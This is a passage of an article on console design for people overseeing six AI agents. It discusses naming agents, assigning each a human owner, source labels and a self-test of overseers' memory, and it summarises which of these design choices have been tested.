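The experiment also did not isolate the effect of the name. ALEX-3 had been the manager's direct report for six months and appeared on the department's chart, while managers in the other group had only recently started using the AI tool. Those managers had also used the tool to produce the drafts themselves, which gives them a clearer reason to feel responsible. Any of these differences could have affected how carefully people checked.

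The managers had only one author to keep track of, so a name could not help them tell several apart. Names do help an overseer tell six agents apart, and a functional name like "migration-0047" is enough to do this without pretending that the agent is a colleague. Unlike "Kevin", it also describes what the agent does.

Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that companies may name their systems but should manage the change in behaviour this can cause. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. The console could show the owner's name next to the agent's.

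### Choices for the six agents

In the table below, "tested" means researchers tried the feature with people supervising or checking AI agents. "Inferred" means the evidence comes from a different setting or only partly matches the feature, and "untested" means there is little evidence either way.

| Choice | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One dashboard showing which agents have finished or need an answer | Tested | Developers completed more tasks and noticed more, but nobody tested their later memory |
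| A checklist of requirements and assumptions linked to the record | Tested | People may find errors faster, but accuracy barely changed and mistakes came with more confidence |
| A fixed window position for each agent | Inferred | Valid locations helped memory in a small laboratory study |
| Functional names with a unique number | Inferred | Distinct names seem to reduce mix-ups between patients, and similar call signs confuse pilots |
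| Typing the agent's name before a risky command | Inferred | Re-entering a patient's identity reduced wrong-patient orders |
| No job titles for agents, and a named person responsible for each | Inferred | The "AI employee" label weakened review in one subgroup |
| A different voice for each agent | Inferred | Distinct voices help listeners over a few seconds |
| A colour for each role | Untested | Memory for colour may not follow the same pattern as memory for other cues |
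| A face for each agent | Untested | Photographs did not make people accurate with six speakers |
| Labels showing who produced a claim and who passed it on | Untested | They supply the missing fact, but people may ignore them or trust the claim too much |

The source labels are worth adding first, although nobody has tested them. They record information that an overseer cannot work out from the message, and they still help when memory fails. Fixed positions and functional names take almost no effort to add. Voices are harder to justify for agents that report in text, since six speaking at once would be hard to follow.

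A team can use the self-test to compare its current display with a new one. Overseers should answer some questions with the console closed, to test what they remember, and others with it open and a time limit of perhaps 30 seconds, to test how easily they can find the source. If a new display improves the second score but lowers the first, overseers should open the console before telling anyone which agent did something.
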